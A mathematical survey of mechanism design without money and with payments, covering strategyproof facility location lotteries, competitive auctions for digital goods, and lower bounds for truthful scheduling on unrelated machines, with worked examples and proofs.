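Repeating the first step many times does give a stronger bound, as an older result for road networks had suggested. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, showed that on trees, which are networks without loops, the best ratio for lotteries approaches 2 as the number of agents grows. In a simple version of the argument, two large groups live 2 km apart, so at least one of them has an expected distance of at least 1 km to the library. Its members now move 1 km down many different side roads that all start at their old home. The library can be on only one of these roads. From the end of any other,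 the route to the library passes the old home, so it is 1 km longer than the route from there. By the lemma, the expected distance from the old home has not fallen, so the agents at the end of some side road have an expected distance of nearly 2 km. These agents then split up in the same way, and the step repeats.

After $T$ stages, some agents expect to travel almost $T+1$ km. The two homes furthest apart are $T+2$ km from each other, so a library halfway between them would be within $(T+2)/2$ km of everybody. The ratio is therefore close to $2(T+1)/(T+2)$, which is 1.8 after eight stages and approaches 2 as $T$ grows. But on a network that is a single loop, Alon, Feldman and colleagues found a lottery with a ratio of 3/2.

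In ordinary space a traveller does not have to go back through the old home, so distances do not simply add up. Hastings and Ivkov (2026) showed in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* that the staged construction still works if each stage uses new directions at right angles to all earlier ones:

1. Half of the agents start at one point and half at another, 2 apart. One of the groups has an expected distance of at least 1. Call its location $p$.
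2. Choose $s$ new directions, all at right angles to each other and to every direction used so far. Split the group at $p$ into $2s$ equal parts, and move each part one unit forwards or backwards along one of these directions.
3. Find the part with the largest expected distance from the library, call its location $p$, and repeat the second step with it.

If the library is at distance $r$ from the old $p$, it cannot lie in the direction of many of the new steps, so most steps are nearly at right angles to the line from $p$ to the library. By Pythagoras's theorem, these steps end at a distance of about $\sqrt{r^2 + 1}$ from the library. The average distance over all parts is at least $\sqrt{r^2 + 1 - 2/s}$. By the lemma, the expected value of $r$ did not fall when the group left. The square of the expected distance therefore grows by at least $1 - 2/s$ in each stage, and after $T$ stages it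 is at least $1 + T(1 - 2/s)$.

Meanwhile, the homes stay fairly close together. The final $p$ is reached by taking $T+1$ unit steps at right angles to each other, starting from the midpoint between the two original groups. The point halfway between that midpoint and $p$ is within $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{T+9}$ of every agent, because each of the other homes is as far from it as $p$ is in all but a few directions. With 100 stages of 100 directions each, some agents have an expected distance of at least $\sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$, while a library at the halfway point would be within 5.22 of everybody, so the ratio is at least 1.9.

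This example needs 10,001 dimensions and more than $10^{230}$ agents. Hastings and Ivkov reduced both numbers by making the steps longer from stage to stage and by spreading the last group over a sphere, as Gomes and colleagues did. For $d \ge 2$ they proved a lower bound of

$$2 - e^{-\Theta(\sqrt d)} - O\!\left(n^{-2/(d-1)}\right).$$

Here $\Theta(\sqrt d)$ stands for a quantity within constant factors of $\sqrt d$, and $O(\cdot)$ for one that is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The first loss comes from having few dimensions and the second from having few agents. In 11 dimensions the second loss shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many agents. No lottery can guarantee a constant ratio below 2, such as 1.99, for every number of agents and dimensions. Barak and Talgam-Cohen, and Nguyễn and colleagues, found their own proofs that the bound tends to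 2 at about the same time.

Lotteries can still achieve an approximation ratio slightly below 2 when the group is small. The *centroid mechanism* builds at the average of all reported locations with probability 1/2 and otherwise at the reported location of a randomly drawn agent. An agent who misreports by a distance $t$ moves the average by $t/n$, which reduces their expected distance to the facility by at most $t/(2n)$. But with probability $1/(2n)$ the mechanism builds at the false location, a distance $t$ from the agent's real one, which adds $t/(2n)$ to the expected distance and cancels the gain.

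To compute the ratio, let $R$ be the optimal longest distance. No two agents live more than $2R$ apart, so a library at a random home is at most $2R$ from anybody. An agent's distance from the average location is at most the agent's average distance from all $n$ reports, which is at most $2R(n-1)/n$ because one of the reports is their own. The expected longest distance is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2R + \tfrac12 \cdot 2R\left(1 - \tfrac1n\right) = \left(2 - \tfrac1n\right) R.$$

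This ratio is 1.5 for two agents, 1.9 for ten and 1.99 for a hundred. Nguyễn and colleagues lowered it in the plane by replacing the average with the centre of the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the reports, and by choosing that centre much less often. Their ratio is about 1.87 for ten agents and 1.984 for a hundred. It also tends to 2 as the number of agents grows, so the best ratio for large groups in the plane lies between 1.605 and 2.

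Coalitions make the problem harder still. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) shows that group-strategyproof lotteries have a ratio of at least 2 in the plane and in higher dimensions, if there are at least three agents and shifting every report by the same amount shifts the library by that amount. On the street, the lottery with weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 is group-strategyproof and still achieves 3/2.

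### Two libraries

When the town builds one library on a street, placing it at the median home minimises the total distance, so a lottery cannot do better. In the plane, a lottery does modestly better. Hastings and Ivkov report that the best deterministic ratio is $\sqrt2$, and that Barak achieved $4/\pi \approx 1.273$ with a universally truthful lottery that draws a random pair of perpendicular axes and takes the median along each.

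The gap becomes much larger when the town builds two libraries and everybody uses the nearer one. Building at the leftmost and rightmost homes is strategyproof. Suppose 100 people live on a street, one at 0, 98 at 1 and one at 1,000. The rule builds at 0 and 1,000, so the 98 people at 1 walk a total of 98. With libraries at 1 and 1,000, the total would be 1. In general, with $n$ people, this rule has a ratio of $n-2$.

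Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed why a deterministic rule cannot be optimal. Their example has one agent at −1, one at 1 and the other $n-2$ at 0. The best total distance is 1. If $n$ is large, one library has to stand almost at 0, since otherwise the total is at least 2. The other library can serve only one of the two outlying agents well. Suppose it stands at or to the left of 0, so that Carla, who lives at 1, has to walk almost 1.

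Now suppose Carla reports 3/2. The optimum is still 1, with libraries at 0 and 3/2. Because the rule is strategyproof, it cannot put a library much less than distance 1 from Carla's true location, so the second library cannot stand between roughly 0 and 2. If it stands near 2, the agent at 3/2 walks 1/2 and the agent at −1 walks about 1, for a total of about 3/2. If it stands to the left of 0, the agent at 3/2 alone walks about 3/2. The ratio is therefore close to 3/2 or higher.

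Later work showed that the loss grows with the number of agents. According to *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015), Lu and colleagues first raised the lower bound to 2 and then, in 2010, to $(n-1)/2$. Fotakis and Tzamos then showed that $n-2$ is the best deterministic ratio on the line.

Lu and colleagues also found a lottery, the *proportional mechanism*, with a ratio of 4 for any number of agents. It draws one agent uniformly at random and builds a library at their home. It then draws a second agent with probability proportional to their distance from the first, and builds the other library at the second agent's home. An isolated agent is far from almost everybody else, so the second draw is likely to select them.

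On the street with 100 people, the first draw usually selects somebody at 1, and the second then selects the agent at 1,000 with probability 99.9%. The main risk is that the first draw selects the agent at 0. The total distance then averages about 178, but this happens only 1% of the time, so it adds less than 2 to the overall average. The expected total is about 3.76, compared with 98 for the deterministic rule. An unlucky draw can make the total distance on the order of $n$ times the optimum, but its probability is on the order of $1/n$. In the sphere examples, by contrast, every home on the sphere is twice as far from somebody as the centre is, so it makes no difference which home the lottery draws.

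The mechanism is truthful in expectation by the following argument. If the first draw selects Anna, honesty gives her a distance of 0. Otherwise, let $a$ be the home of the first agent drawn and $u$ Anna's distance from it. Let $D$ be the total distance from $a$ to everybody except Anna. Call a false address's distance from $a$ $u'$ and its distance from Anna's home $r$. Finally, let $A$ be the sum, over the other agents, of their distance from $a$ times the distance Anna would have to walk if the second draw selected them. Anna's expected distance is

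$$\frac{A}{D + u} \;\text{ if she is honest, and }\; \frac{A + u' \min(u, r)}{D + u'} \;\text{ if she lies.}$$

The extra term in the second fraction is there because the second library may end up at the false address. Lying can help only by increasing the denominator, which requires $u' > u$. Anna never has to walk further than $u$, so $A \le uD$, and cross-multiplying shows that the lie does not pay if

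$$u' \min(u, r) \;\ge\; u\,(u' - u).$$

If $u \le r$, the left side is $u'u$, which is larger than the right side. If $r < u$, the triangle inequality gives $u' - u \le r$, so the right side is at most $ur$, which is less than $u'r$. So lying does not help in either case.

Ma and Peng (2026), in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, lowered the ratio from 4 to 11/3 in August 2026. They combine the proportional mechanism with one that draws both agents at once, choosing each pair with probability proportional to the distance between them. That mechanism also has a ratio of 4, but the two do badly on different inputs. Ma and Peng measure how spread out the agents are around the optimal libraries by a number $h$ between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if most of the total distance comes from agents who live very close to a library compared with the distance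 between the libraries. The proportional mechanism has a ratio of at most $4 - h/2$ and the other one of at most $3 + h$. Running the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives

$$\tfrac23\left(4 - \tfrac h2\right) + \tfrac13\,(3 + h) = \tfrac{11}{3}$$

whatever $h$ is. The combined mechanism is strategyproof on the line, in the plane and in any other Euclidean space, though not for every possible system of distances.

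Ma and Peng also raised the lower bound for lotteries from 1.045 to 1.207. Put $m$ agents at 0, $m$ at 1 and a smaller group of $k$ at 1/2. The optimal total is $k/2$, with libraries at 0 and 1. Let $a$ be the expected distance from 1/2 to the nearer library. Two libraries cannot cover all three of 0, 1/2 and 1, so the distances from these points to their nearer libraries add up to at least 1/2, and the expected total is at least $m(\frac12 - a) + ka$. Because $k < m$, this bound is larger when $a$ is smaller.

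Next, one of the agents at 1/2 claims to live far away, at $-m$. The optimal total for the new reports is $m$, with libraries at $-m$ and 1/2. By strategyproofness, the expected distance from 1/2 is still at least $a$, and this applies to all $k - 1$ agents who remain there. The expected total is therefore at least $m + (k-1)a$, so a large $a$ also gives a large ratio. If $k$ is about $0.586\,m$ and $m$ is large, the two ratios are equal at $a \approx 0.354$, where both are about 1.207. A single lie gives a strong bound because the other agents in the middle group live at the same point as the liar.

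If the town builds two libraries on a street and cares about the longest distance, the gap between deterministic and randomised mechanisms is again small. Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed that the best deterministic ratio is 2 and found a lottery that achieves 5/3. The lower bound for lotteries is 3/2.

### A fixed list of building sites

Towns can rarely build just anywhere. Kanellopoulos and Voudouris study two different facilities, such as a library and a swimming pool, which must go to two different sites from a fixed list. Everybody knows who wants to use which facility, but homes are private. An agent's cost is the total distance to the facilities they use. In October 2026 Kanellopoulos and Voudouris completed most of the picture for deterministic rules and universally truthful lotteries:

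| Homes and sites | Goal | Best deterministic ratio | Best universally truthful ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a line | Smallest total cost | 7 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| On a line | Smallest maximum cost | 3 | 3 |
| Any distances | Smallest total cost | $2n-1$ | 4 for large $n$ |
| Any distances | Smallest maximum cost | 5 | between 3.75 and 3.8 |

"Any distances" means that the distances only have to satisfy the triangle inequality. For total cost in this setting, the deterministic bound follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because homes can be placed so that their owners rank the sites in any order. If only the library matters and there are at least three sites, a deterministic strategyproof rule with a finite ratio has a dictator. Suppose the dictator lives almost halfway between two sites that are 2 apart, slightly closer to the first, and everybody else lives at the second.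 The rule builds at the first site, for a total of about $1 + 2(n-1) = 2n-1$, while building at the second would give a total of about 1. With 100 agents the ratio is about 199. A lottery that draws the dictator at random builds at the first site only 1% of the time, and its expected total on this input is about 2.98. The general lottery has a ratio of 4 because the two facilities can compete for the same site.

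For maximum cost on the line, a universally truthful lottery does no better than a deterministic rule. Let the sites be at 0, 1, 2, …. Anna and Ben use only the library, and they live just to the left of $\ell - \frac12$ and just to the right of $\ell + \frac12$, for some site $\ell$. Building at $\ell$ would put both of them about 1/2 from the library. However, the site closest to Anna is $\ell - 1$ and the site closest to Ben is $\ell + 1$. A deterministic strategyproof rule with a finite ratio builds at the median of these two sites and some fixed site $\tau$. Unless $\tau$ is $\ell$, it picks $\ell - 1$ or $\ell + 1$, which leaves one of them about 3/2 away. If the adversary draws $\ell$ at random from a long list of sites, the average ratio is close to 3 for every such rule and therefore for every lottery over them. Lotteries that are truthful only in expectation might do better, since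 the best lower bound that Kanellopoulos and Voudouris cite for them is 2.

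## Selling digital goods: an impossibility that depends on equal treatment

A shop that sells downloads can quote each customer a different price, whereas a town has to choose one library location for everybody. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla would pay 10, 7 and 4 for a film, and that extra copies cost the seller nothing. VCG maximises total value, so it gives everybody a copy. Each person's copy takes nothing away from the others, so all three pay 0. A seller who wants revenue needs a different mechanism. In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues asked how much revenue a truthful auction can guarantee if $n$ bidders want one copy each and the seller knows nothing about their values in advance.

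### Prices computed from the other bids

Anna's bid can determine whether she buys but not the price she faces, as in every truthful mechanism. So if losers pay nothing, a deterministic auction is truthful exactly when it offers each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it price computed only from the other bids.

A universally truthful auction draws such a pricing rule at random. Ben-Zwi and Newman (2011) note in *Optimal Bi-Valued Auctions* that requiring only truthfulness in expectation does not let an auction achieve more here. If Anna's chance of winning rises with her bid, a suitable random price gives her the same chance and the same expected payment at every bid.

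### The best single price

With bids of 10, 7 and 4, a price of 10 earns 10, a price of 7 earns 14 and a price of 4 earns 12. Goldberg and colleagues compare an auction with the best single price that sells at least two copies. If $b_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest bid, this benchmark is

$$\max_{2 \le k \le n} k\, b_{(k)}.$$

Without the two-copy condition, no auction has a finite ratio. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) shows why with an example of one buyer. If the buyer's value can be anything between 1 and $h$, a fixed price must be 1 to guarantee a sale, so its ratio is $h$. The best random price has a ratio of $1 + \ln h$, or about 5.6 for $h = 100$, which is much better but still grows without limit as $h$ increases. The same problem arises in a large auction if one bidder's value is far larger than all the others.

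Another possible benchmark is the sum of all bids, which a seller who knew every value could collect. If 100 bidders bid 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 1, the bids add up to about 519, while no single price earns more than 100. But Goldberg and colleagues proved that an auction can never earn more than the best single price if a higher bid always gives at least as good a chance of winning at any given price. All the auctions they propose have this property.

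### Why equal treatment fails without randomness

A natural auction offers each bidder the single price that would earn the most from the other bidders. It earns close to the maximum if there are many bidders and their values are independent draws from the same distribution on a bounded range. But suppose ten people bid 10 and ninety bid 1. Each low bidder faces ten high bids and 89 low ones, so a price of 10 would earn 100 from the others and a price of 1 would earn 99. The auction offers 10, and the low bidder refuses. Each high bidder faces nine high bids and 90 low ones, so a price of 10 would earn 90 and a price of 1 would earn 99. The auction offers 1, and the high bidder accepts. The total revenue is 10, although offering everybody either price would have earned 100.

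Goldberg and colleagues showed that every deterministic auction that treats bidders alike has this flaw. Suppose all bids are 1 or $h$. Under equal treatment, a bidder's price can depend only on the number $j$ of other bids that are high, so call it $f(j)$. If $f(0)$ were above 1, nobody would buy when everybody bids 1, so $f(0) \le 1$. Let $k$ be the largest number with $f(k) \le 1$, and consider the input with $k+1$ high bids.

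Each high bidder faces $k$ other high bids and pays at most 1. Each low bidder faces $k+1$ high bids and refuses. The revenue is therefore at most $k+1$. If there are at least two high bidders, a single price of $h$ would earn $h(k+1)$, so the ratio is at least $h$. If there is only one, a single price of 1 would earn $n$, so the ratio is at least $n$. With $h = n$, the ratio is at least $n$ in both cases.

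The second-price rule, which offers each bidder a price equal to the highest of the other bids, matches this bound. It earns at least the second-highest bid, and the benchmark is at most $n$ times that bid.

### The lower bound for lotteries

A lottery can do much better, but not arbitrarily well. To prove this, Goldberg and colleagues draw each bid independently from the *equal-revenue distribution*, in which

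$$\Pr(\text{bid} \ge z) = \frac1z \quad \text{for } z \ge 1.$$

A price of $p \ge 1$ sells with probability $1/p$, so it earns $p \cdot \frac1p = 1$ on average. A price below 1 earns less. Computing Anna's price from the other bids does not help, because they contain no information about her bid. Every deterministic truthful auction therefore earns at most $n$ on average. By the maximisation version of Yao's principle, every lottery over such auctions has a ratio of at least the benchmark's average divided by $n$.

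With two bidders, the benchmark is twice the lower bid. Both bids are at least $z$ with probability $1/z^2$, so the average of the lower bid is

$$1 + \int_1^\infty \frac{dz}{z^2} = 2.$$

The benchmark averages 4 and the auction's revenue averages at most 2, so the ratio is at least 2. The second-price auction achieves a ratio of 2, so randomness does not help with two bidders.

With three bidders, the benchmark is at least $z$ if two bids are at least $z/2$ or all three are at least $z/3$. Take $z \ge 3$. The first event has probability

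$$3\left(\frac2z\right)^2\left(1 - \frac2z\right) + \left(\frac2z\right)^3 = \frac{12}{z^2} - \frac{16}{z^3}.$$

The other way to reach $z$ is for all three bids to be at least $z/3$ with at most one of them reaching $z/2$. A bid falls between $z/3$ and $z/2$ with probability $3/z - 2/z = 1/z$, so this adds $1/z^3 + 3 \cdot \frac2z \cdot \frac1{z^2} = 7/z^3$. The benchmark is never below 3, because all bids are at least 1. Its average is therefore

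$$3 + \int_3^\infty \left(\frac{12}{z^2} - \frac{9}{z^3}\right) dz = 3 + 4 - \frac12 = \frac{13}{2},$$

and the ratio is at least $\frac{13}{2} / 3 = \frac{13}{6}$, or about 2.17. For $n$ bidders the bound is

$$\lambda_n = 1 - \sum_{i=2}^{n} \left(-\frac1n\right)^{i-1} \frac{i}{i-1} \binom{n-1}{i-1}.$$

It rises with $n$ towards a limit of about 2.42.

### Auctions that learn prices from a random sample

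The first randomised auctions with a constant ratio split the bidders into two groups by coin tosses, much like the random partition into jurors and candidates. The *random sampling optimal price* auction computes the best single price for each group and offers it to the other group. If bids stay within a fixed range and the number of bidders grows, the auction's revenue approaches that of the best single price.

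The random sampling auction does badly on inputs with two high bids. Suppose Anna and Ben bid slightly different large amounts and everybody else bids almost nothing. If the coin flips put Anna and Ben in the same group, the auction earns almost nothing. If they land in different groups, the lower bidder refuses a price equal to the higher bid, and the higher bidder pays the lower bid. The seller therefore collects half a large payment on average, while the benchmark is two large payments, so the ratio is 4. Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013), in *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods*, proved that the ratio is never above 4.68, and never above 4 if at least six bids reach the benchmark's price. The upper bound of 4 on all inputs is still a conjecture.

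Goldberg and colleagues reached a competitive ratio of 4 with a variant that passes a revenue target between the groups instead of a price. The auction computes each group's best single-price revenue and tries to raise that amount from the other group. To raise $R$, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$ highest bidders each bid at least $R/k$, and charges each of them $R/k$. If no such $k$ exists, nobody in that group buys.

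Suppose the coins put Anna and Carla, with bids of 10 and 4, in one group and Ben, with a bid of 7, in the other. The best single-price revenues are 10 and 7. Ben refuses to pay 10, but Anna and Carla can raise 7 by paying 3.50 each. In general, the revenue is at least the smaller of the two groups' best revenues. If the benchmark sells $k$ copies at a price $p$, and $k'$ of its buyers are in one group and $k''$ in the other, the revenue is at least $p \cdot \min(k', k'')$. On average, $\min(k', k'')$ is at least $k/4$, with equality when $k$ is 2 or 3, so the ratio is at most 4.

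Later auctions lowered the ratio to 3.39, 3.25 and 3.12. *Optimal Competitive Auctions* (Chen, Gravin and Lu, 2014) then proved that the lower bound $\lambda_n$ is achievable for every $n$. Under the equal-revenue distribution, each bidder's random price earns at most 1 on average, which limits the revenue an auction can earn on any set of inputs. An auction with a ratio of $\lambda$ must earn at least $1/\lambda$ of the benchmark on every input, so it cannot exist if the revenue required on some set exceeds that set's limit. The paper shows that the auction does exist if the required revenue stays within the limit on every set that raising a bid never leaves. For this benchmark, the set of all inputs is the tightest case, and it gives exactly $\lambda_n$.

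The proof does not give a short description of the auction. Prasad, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auctions with Price Predictions*, still treat $\lambda_n$ as the exact optimum, but point out that the system of inequalities a seller would have to solve grows rapidly with the number of bidders. They suggest the auctions with ratios of 4 and 4.68 as practical substitutes.

### Replacing coins with unequal treatment

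Randomness may help an auction only because it allows different prices for bidders in the same situation. *Derandomization of Auctions* (Aggarwal, Fiat and colleagues, 2011) studies deterministic auctions whose prices may depend on who the bidders are, for instance on their places in a list.

Under the strict benchmark, unequal treatment does not help. Suppose a deterministic auction had a ratio below $n$. When everybody bids 1, somebody must buy, say Anna. If she alone raises her bid to a huge amount, her price stays at 1 or less and the benchmark is still $n$. Revenue must exceed 1, so at least one other person buys too. Now consider $n$ huge bids for Anna, each many times larger than the last. There are only $n-1$ other bidders, so one of them, say Ben, buys both when Anna bids some amount $x$ and when she bids a much larger amount $y$.

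Let Ben bid more than $y$. Ben still pays at most 1 whether Anna bids $x$ or $y$. Anna's price may change, but it is the same for both of her bids. If it is at most $x$, the auction earns little more than $x$ when she bids $y$, while a single price of $y$ would earn $2y$. If it is above $x$, she does not buy when she bids $x$, and the auction earns less than $n$, while a single price of $x$ would earn $2x$. Since $x$ and $y$ can be as large and as far apart as we like, the ratio cannot be below $n$, so no deterministic auction does better than the second-price rule by this measure.

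These inputs depend on one or two bids that are much larger than all the others. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore allow the auction to lose a fixed multiple of the highest bid $h$ in addition to a constant factor, and in return they drop the two-copy condition from the benchmark. Deterministic auctions with equal treatment still fail. With a million bidders and bids of 1 or 100, the best price earns at least a million, and the earlier argument gives an input on which such an auction earns at most a hundredth of what the best price earns. Allowing an additional loss of a few times $h$, which is only a few hundred, is not enough to make up the difference.

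With unequal treatment, a deterministic auction can earn at least a quarter of the best single-price revenue, minus $h$. It imitates a randomised auction that needs only one coin toss. To replace the coin toss for Anna, the auction writes the bids in list order, changes hers to infinity and counts the swaps of adjacent bids needed to sort the row from high to low. An even count means heads and an odd count means tails. If Anna, Ben and Carla bid 10, 7 and 4, the rows are (∞, 7, 4), (10, ∞, 4) and (10, 7, ∞), which need 0, 1 and 2 swaps. No bidder's own bid affects their coin, but the coins always alternate from the highest bidder to the lowest.

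The auction then sets a revenue target for each bidder:

1. It computes the best single-price revenue from the other bids. If the best price for everybody sells at least two copies, leaving one bidder out reduces this revenue by at most half.
2. It doubles the result and rounds it down to an even power of two (1, 4, 16, 64, …) for heads or an odd power (2, 8, 32, 128, …) for tails.
3. It offers the bidder the price at which the method described above would raise this target.

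Suppose the best revenue is 100. Without any one bidder, the best revenue is between 50 and 100, which the auction doubles to between 100 and 200. For bidders with heads, the auction rounds this down to an even power of 2, which is always 64, so they all have the same target. For bidders with tails, it rounds down to an odd power, which may be 32 or 128. In general, at least one of the two roundings gives everybody the same target, between half the best revenue and all of it. If all bidders used that rounding, the auction would raise the whole target. Because the coins alternate, about half of the buyers use it, and they alone pay at least a quarter of the best revenue, minus at most one payment.

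Aggarwal and colleagues also proved that any randomised truthful auction has a deterministic counterpart that always earns at least a quarter of the randomised auction's expected revenue, minus $2h$. The counterpart may take exponential time to compute.

When all bids are 1 or $h$, even the constant factor disappears. If $n_h$ people bid $h$, the best single price earns $\max(n, h\,n_h)$. Ben-Zwi and Newman found a deterministic auction with unequal treatment whose revenue falls short of this by on the order of $\sqrt{nh}$, and they proved that no randomised auction can guarantee a loss of smaller order. In their proof, each bid is $h$ with probability $1/h$, so every price again earns at most 1 per bidder on average. The best single price earns more than $n$ on average because the number of high bids varies by chance. With a million bidders and $h = 100$, $\sqrt{nh}$ is 10,000, or 1% of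 the best price's minimum revenue.

Charging people different prices based on their place in a list gives them a reason to lie about who they are. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the seller can restore equal treatment by shuffling the list at random before the auction. The revenue guarantee still holds for every result of the shuffle, not only on average.

### When the seller has a predicted price

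Sellers often have past data that suggest a good price. Prasad and colleagues showed that a deterministic auction cannot both benefit from an accurate prediction and limit the loss from a wrong one, even if it treats bidders unequally. Suppose the prediction is a very high price $H$. If Anna bids $H$ and everybody else bids a small amount $L$, the prediction is right, and the auction must charge Anna more than $L$ to keep its ratio finite. The same argument applies to any other bidder in Anna's place. If everybody bids $L$, each bidder still faces a price above $L$, because that price depends only on the others' bids, so nobody buys.

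A lottery can do both. Let $r$ be its ratio to the best single price when the prediction is right, and $s$ its ratio to the two-copy benchmark on any input. Prasad and colleagues proved that every universally truthful auction satisfies

$$\frac1r + \frac{\lambda_n}{s} \le 1.$$

The seller can achieve every trade-off that this allows by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, between charging everybody the predicted price and running the optimal auction without a prediction. If the two are equally likely, the ratio is 2 when the prediction is right and at most $2\lambda_n$, or just under 5, when it is wrong.

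## Scheduling unrelated machines: the deterministic bound of n

The VCG mechanism treats all machines alike and achieves a ratio of $n$ for $n$ machines, the best possible for a deterministic strategyproof mechanism. Proving that no such mechanism does better took more than twenty years. Treating machines unequally therefore does not improve the ratio, whereas in digital-goods auctions, treating bidders unequally can replace randomisation.

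### One auction per task

In the problem Nisan and Ronen posed in 1999, $n$ machines must process $m$ tasks, and machine $i$ needs time $t_{ij}$ for task $j$. The machines are *unrelated*, meaning their relative speeds can vary arbitrarily from task to task. Only a machine's owner knows its times. Each task goes to one machine, and an owner's utility is the payment minus the machine's total working time. The designer wants a small makespan and does not care how much it pays.

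VCG runs a separate second-price auction for each task. The task goes to the fastest machine, and that machine's owner receives a payment equal to the second-lowest reported time. If machine A needs 10 minutes for a task and the next fastest machine needs 11, A's owner receives 11 and gains 1. As in the auction for the painting, the price does not depend on the winner's own report, so an owner cannot gain by lying.

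VCG's ratio is at most $n$, as the first section showed, and also at most $m$, because each task's time on its fastest machine is at most the length of the optimal schedule. *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2020) gives the ratio as the smaller of $m$ and $n$. An input with ties attains a ratio of $n$, which the earlier three-machine example only approached. If $n$ tasks each need 1 hour on every machine and A wins all ties, A works for $n$ hours, whereas giving each machine one task would take 1 hour.

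### What truthfulness forces on allocations

A lower bound has to cover every possible payment rule, so it helps to have a condition on allocations that doesn't mention payments. Suppose that one machine's times change from $t_j$ to $t'_j$ while the other reports stay the same. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the machine gets task $j$ before the change and 0 if it does not, and let $x'_j$ be the same for the allocation after the change. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the payments. An owner with either list of times must not gain by reporting the other:

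$$P - \sum_j t_j x_j \;\ge\; P' - \sum_j t_j x'_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad P' - \sum_j t'_j x'_j \;\ge\; P - \sum_j t'_j x_j.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

$$\sum_j (t'_j - t_j)(x'_j - x_j) \;\le\; 0.$$

This condition is *weak monotonicity*. With a single task, it means a machine cannot win the task by becoming slower. With several tasks, a machine may gain a task that has become an hour slower if it also gains one that has become three hours faster, since $1 - 3$ is negative. Saks and Yu proved the converse for scheduling: every allocation rule that satisfies weak monotonicity has payments that make it truthful. A designer can therefore ignore payments and look for a good allocation rule with this property.

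Most of the lower bounds use one consequence of monotonicity. If a machine's times fall for all the tasks it holds and rise for all the others, it keeps exactly the tasks it had. For a task it holds, $t'_j - t_j$ is negative and $x'_j - x_j$ is 0 or −1. For any other task, $t'_j - t_j$ is positive and $x'_j - x_j$ is 0 or 1. The products $(t'_j - t_j)(x'_j - x_j)$ are therefore never negative, but monotonicity requires their sum to be at most 0, so every product is 0 and $x'_j = x_j$ for every task. The other machines may still exchange tasks among themselves.

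### Two machines and four equal tasks

With only two machines, fixing one machine's tasks also fixes the other's. An earlier section used three tasks to show that no deterministic truthful mechanism for two machines has a ratio below 2. Nisan and Ronen's own proof starts from identical tasks, and four of them are enough. Machines A and B each need 1 hour per task. We can assume that B gets at least as many tasks as A.

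If B gets all four tasks, it works for 4 hours. The optimum is 2 hours, so the ratio is already 2.

Suppose each machine gets two tasks, A tasks 1 and 2 and B tasks 3 and 4. This allocation is optimal, so the adversary changes the input, lowering A's times for tasks 1 and 2 to $\varepsilon$ and raising its times for tasks 3 and 4 to $1 + \varepsilon$. The allocation does not change, so B still works for 2 hours. Moving task 3 to A would reduce the makespan to $1 + 3\varepsilon$, so the ratio approaches 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

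Finally, suppose A gets only task 1. The adversary first lowers A's time for task 1 to $\varepsilon$ and raises its other times to $1 + \varepsilon$. Then it changes B's times, lowering them to $\varepsilon$ for task 2 and to $1 - \varepsilon$ for tasks 3 and 4, and raising the time for task 1. Neither step moves a task. The times are now:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
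| Machine A | $\varepsilon$ (gets it) | $1+\varepsilon$ | $1+\varepsilon$ | $1+\varepsilon$ |
| Machine B | $1+\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ (gets it) | $1-\varepsilon$ (gets it) | $1-\varepsilon$ (gets it) |

B works for $2 - \varepsilon$ hours. If A took task 3, both machines would finish within $1 + 2\varepsilon$ hours, so the ratio again approaches 2. The bound also holds for any larger number of machines if the additional ones are extremely slow.

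### The conjecture and the first improvements

Nisan and Ronen proved their conjectured bound of $n$ for some restricted classes of mechanism. In one of these classes, the payment for a set of tasks is the sum of separate payments for the tasks in it. Suppose there are $n^2$ tasks, each of which takes any machine 1 hour. Some machine, say A, gets at least $n$ of them, and the payment for each must be at least 1. Now suppose A's time falls to $1 - \varepsilon$ for $n$ of these tasks and to $\varepsilon$ for all the others. The payments offered to A do not depend on A's report, so A still profits from each of the $n$ tasks and keeps them all. A therefore works for at least $n(1 - \varepsilon)$ hours. If each machine did one of the $n$ tasks and A also did all the short ones, they would finish in about 1 hour.

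A general mechanism can pay a machine less for two tasks together than the sum of what it would pay for each alone, which discourages the machine from accumulating work. The question was whether such bundle payments could lower the ratio.

In Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali, in *A lower bound for scheduling mechanisms*, the bound rises to $1 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.41, for three or more machines. The proof gives machines A, B and C a private task each, which takes its owner's machine no time and any other machine practically forever. A mechanism with a finite ratio must leave a private task where it is, so its term in the weak-monotonicity sum is always 0. The adversary can therefore lengthen a private task and the machine still keeps its other tasks. (The argument below leaves out the tiny changes that make every inequality strict.)

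Two more tasks are open to all three machines and take each of them $\sqrt2$ hours. Some machine, say A, gets at least one. Now let A need only 1 hour for each open task. If the ratio is below $1 + \sqrt2$, A must get both:

- If A had both tasks at $\sqrt2$ hours, it keeps both when its times fall to 1.
- If A had only one, look at what happens when it needs 0 hours for one open task and 1 for the other. If another machine, say B, gets one of them, the adversary lengthens B's private task to 1 hour. B then works for $1 + \sqrt2$ hours, although everybody could finish in 1 hour if A did both open tasks. So A must get both tasks at times 0 and 1, whichever of the two takes 0. At times 1 and 1, A cannot hold just one task, because it would still hold just one after that task's time fell to 0. It cannot hold neither, because it would still hold neither after both times rose to $\sqrt2$.

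The adversary now lengthens A's private task to $\sqrt2$ hours. A keeps the open tasks and works for $2 + \sqrt2$ hours, but B and C could each have done one of the open tasks in $\sqrt2$ hours. The ratio is $(2 + \sqrt2)/\sqrt2 = 1 + \sqrt2$.

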